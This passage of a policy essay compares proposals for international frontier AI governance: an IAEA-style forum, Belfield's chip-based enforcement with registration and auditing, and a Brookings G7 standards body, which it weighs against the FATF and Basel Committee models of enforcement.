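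Altman wants an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the US in the lead. It would certify countries as well as companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. This gives countries without a developer more reason to join than countries with good models of their own. The plan also depends on other countries trusting the US to follow the forum's rules when they are inconvenient. The IAEA itself cannot punish a state. Its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

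Axios notes that critics fear such plans could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies. The risk is greatest in Hassabis' plan, because the industry would pay for the programme and provide much of the expertise. A government could still accept the testing while charging small developers less and keeping company staff out of decisions about their rivals.

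### Belfield's four linked institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to solve the problem of enforcement with computer chips. He proposes four institutions:

1. **National regulation.** Developers tell their government before a frontier training run and assess its risks. Later, they may need approval to begin training and to release the model.
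2. **An International AI Agency.** It grows out of the International Network, helps countries share the benefits of AI and checks whether their national rules meet agreed safeguards.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Only states with a certified system of regulation may import the most advanced chips. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
4. **An allied partnership.** The US, its allies and companies train frontier models together in heavily guarded facilities, starting with a pilot project.

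The first three build on each other. A government regulates its developers, the agency certifies the government, and the certificate lets the country buy chips. To make this enforceable, officials would first give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owner. Auditors could then inspect chips at random. They could also send a chip a cryptographic puzzle that it can answer in time only if it is not busy with other work. A late answer would suggest that somebody was using the chip for an unreported training run, and the auditor would learn nothing about the data on the chip.

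Belfield's case rests on how few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59 manufacturers. Regulators would also have only five to ten large developers to watch. Unlike a fine, a ban on chips would work before a dangerous model existed.

The threat of withholding chips works least well against the countries that supply them. Nobody could easily withhold American-designed chips from the US, so the country with the most frontier developers would face the least pressure to accept inspections. Allies that manufacture the chips, or the machines for making them, could apply some pressure, but they would seriously harm themselves by doing so. A country that designs and makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, would also lose less if it were denied foreign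 ones.

Belfield acknowledges that his plan assumes progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make the plan less useful. Chip controls would also miss a small model trained on a stronger one's answers, but they would still cover the large training runs that produce the stronger models.

The allied partnership is the most ambitious part of the plan. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one led by a single company or state. It would also give the participating governments access to the model, because they would own part of it. But it would concentrate extraordinary power in one project and give outsiders a strong reason to build a rival. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase, when a race may already be under way.

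### What finance can teach about enforcement

At Évian, Hassabis told G7 leaders that AI needed a US-led standards body that worked with other democracies, while Altman urged them not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the proposed standards body, but says governments and civil society should help write the standards and companies should have to follow them. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors and states that donations do not influence its findings.

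Companies already write technical standards together, such as those that let AI agents communicate. Brookings wants to add standards for how companies behave, including audits and fair access to computing power. It is as concerned with competition as with safety, but its argument about enforcement applies to both. It gives two examples from finance, though its account of their history is only partly right.

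The G7 established the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and FATF took on terrorist financing in October 2001. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after a West German bank collapsed. Brookings incorrectly writes that the G7 created the committee after the 2008 crisis. That crisis led the committee to issue Basel III, a stricter set of rules.

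The committee already had staff, shared definitions and decades of practice when the crisis gave governments a reason to tighten the rules. Brookings' version suggests instead that leaders can respond to a crisis by founding a committee and soon have working global rules. For anyone planning an AI body, the actual history is an argument for funding the dull work on measurement now.

**How FATF enforces its standards.** FATF's members review one another's laws against a common list of recommendations, and FATF publishes the names of countries with serious failings. It cannot fine these countries, but banks then check transactions with them more closely or refuse the transactions. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that being on the "grey list", the milder of FATF's two lists, reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

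An AI version would need someone to enforce the list, as banks do. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could do this by refusing customers in listed countries, much as Belfield proposes. But being listed hurts a small economy more than a large one. Few governments would cut themselves off from American or Chinese models because a review had criticised the regulator in either country.

**How Basel rules take effect.** The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, so national authorities write them into their own rules and apply them to the banks they supervise. The committee then reviews the results. In 2014 it judged the EU's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", but no penalty followed. The US, the UK and the EU all missed the agreed start date of January 2023 for the final part of Basel III.

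Brookings is right that banks cannot treat the rules as voluntary once a regulator has adopted them, but governments can and do delay adopting them. The Basel method still suits frontier AI better than a blacklist because it sets a minimum that countries may exceed and needs action mainly from the few governments that supervise the largest developers. It would not bind a government that refused to put that minimum into law.

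Neither example helps much with Brookings' other demand, for public participation. Central banks and supervisors make up the Basel Committee, and governments run FATF. Both consult outsiders, but civil society has no vote in either. That can leave rules open to misuse, as when some governments used FATF's rules on terrorist financing to restrict charities. In 2023 FATF rewrote the relevant recommendation to discourage this.

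An AI standards body could make the same mistake if, for example, it required so much monitoring that developers kept every private conversation. Privacy groups would probably notice the problem before the engineers did, but only if they had a seat on the body and could afford to attend its meetings. A large developer can send paid staff to every drafting meeting for two years, while a small charity may manage two or three meetings. Public participation therefore needs its own budget for travel, salaries and independent technical advice, which a levy on developers could fund.
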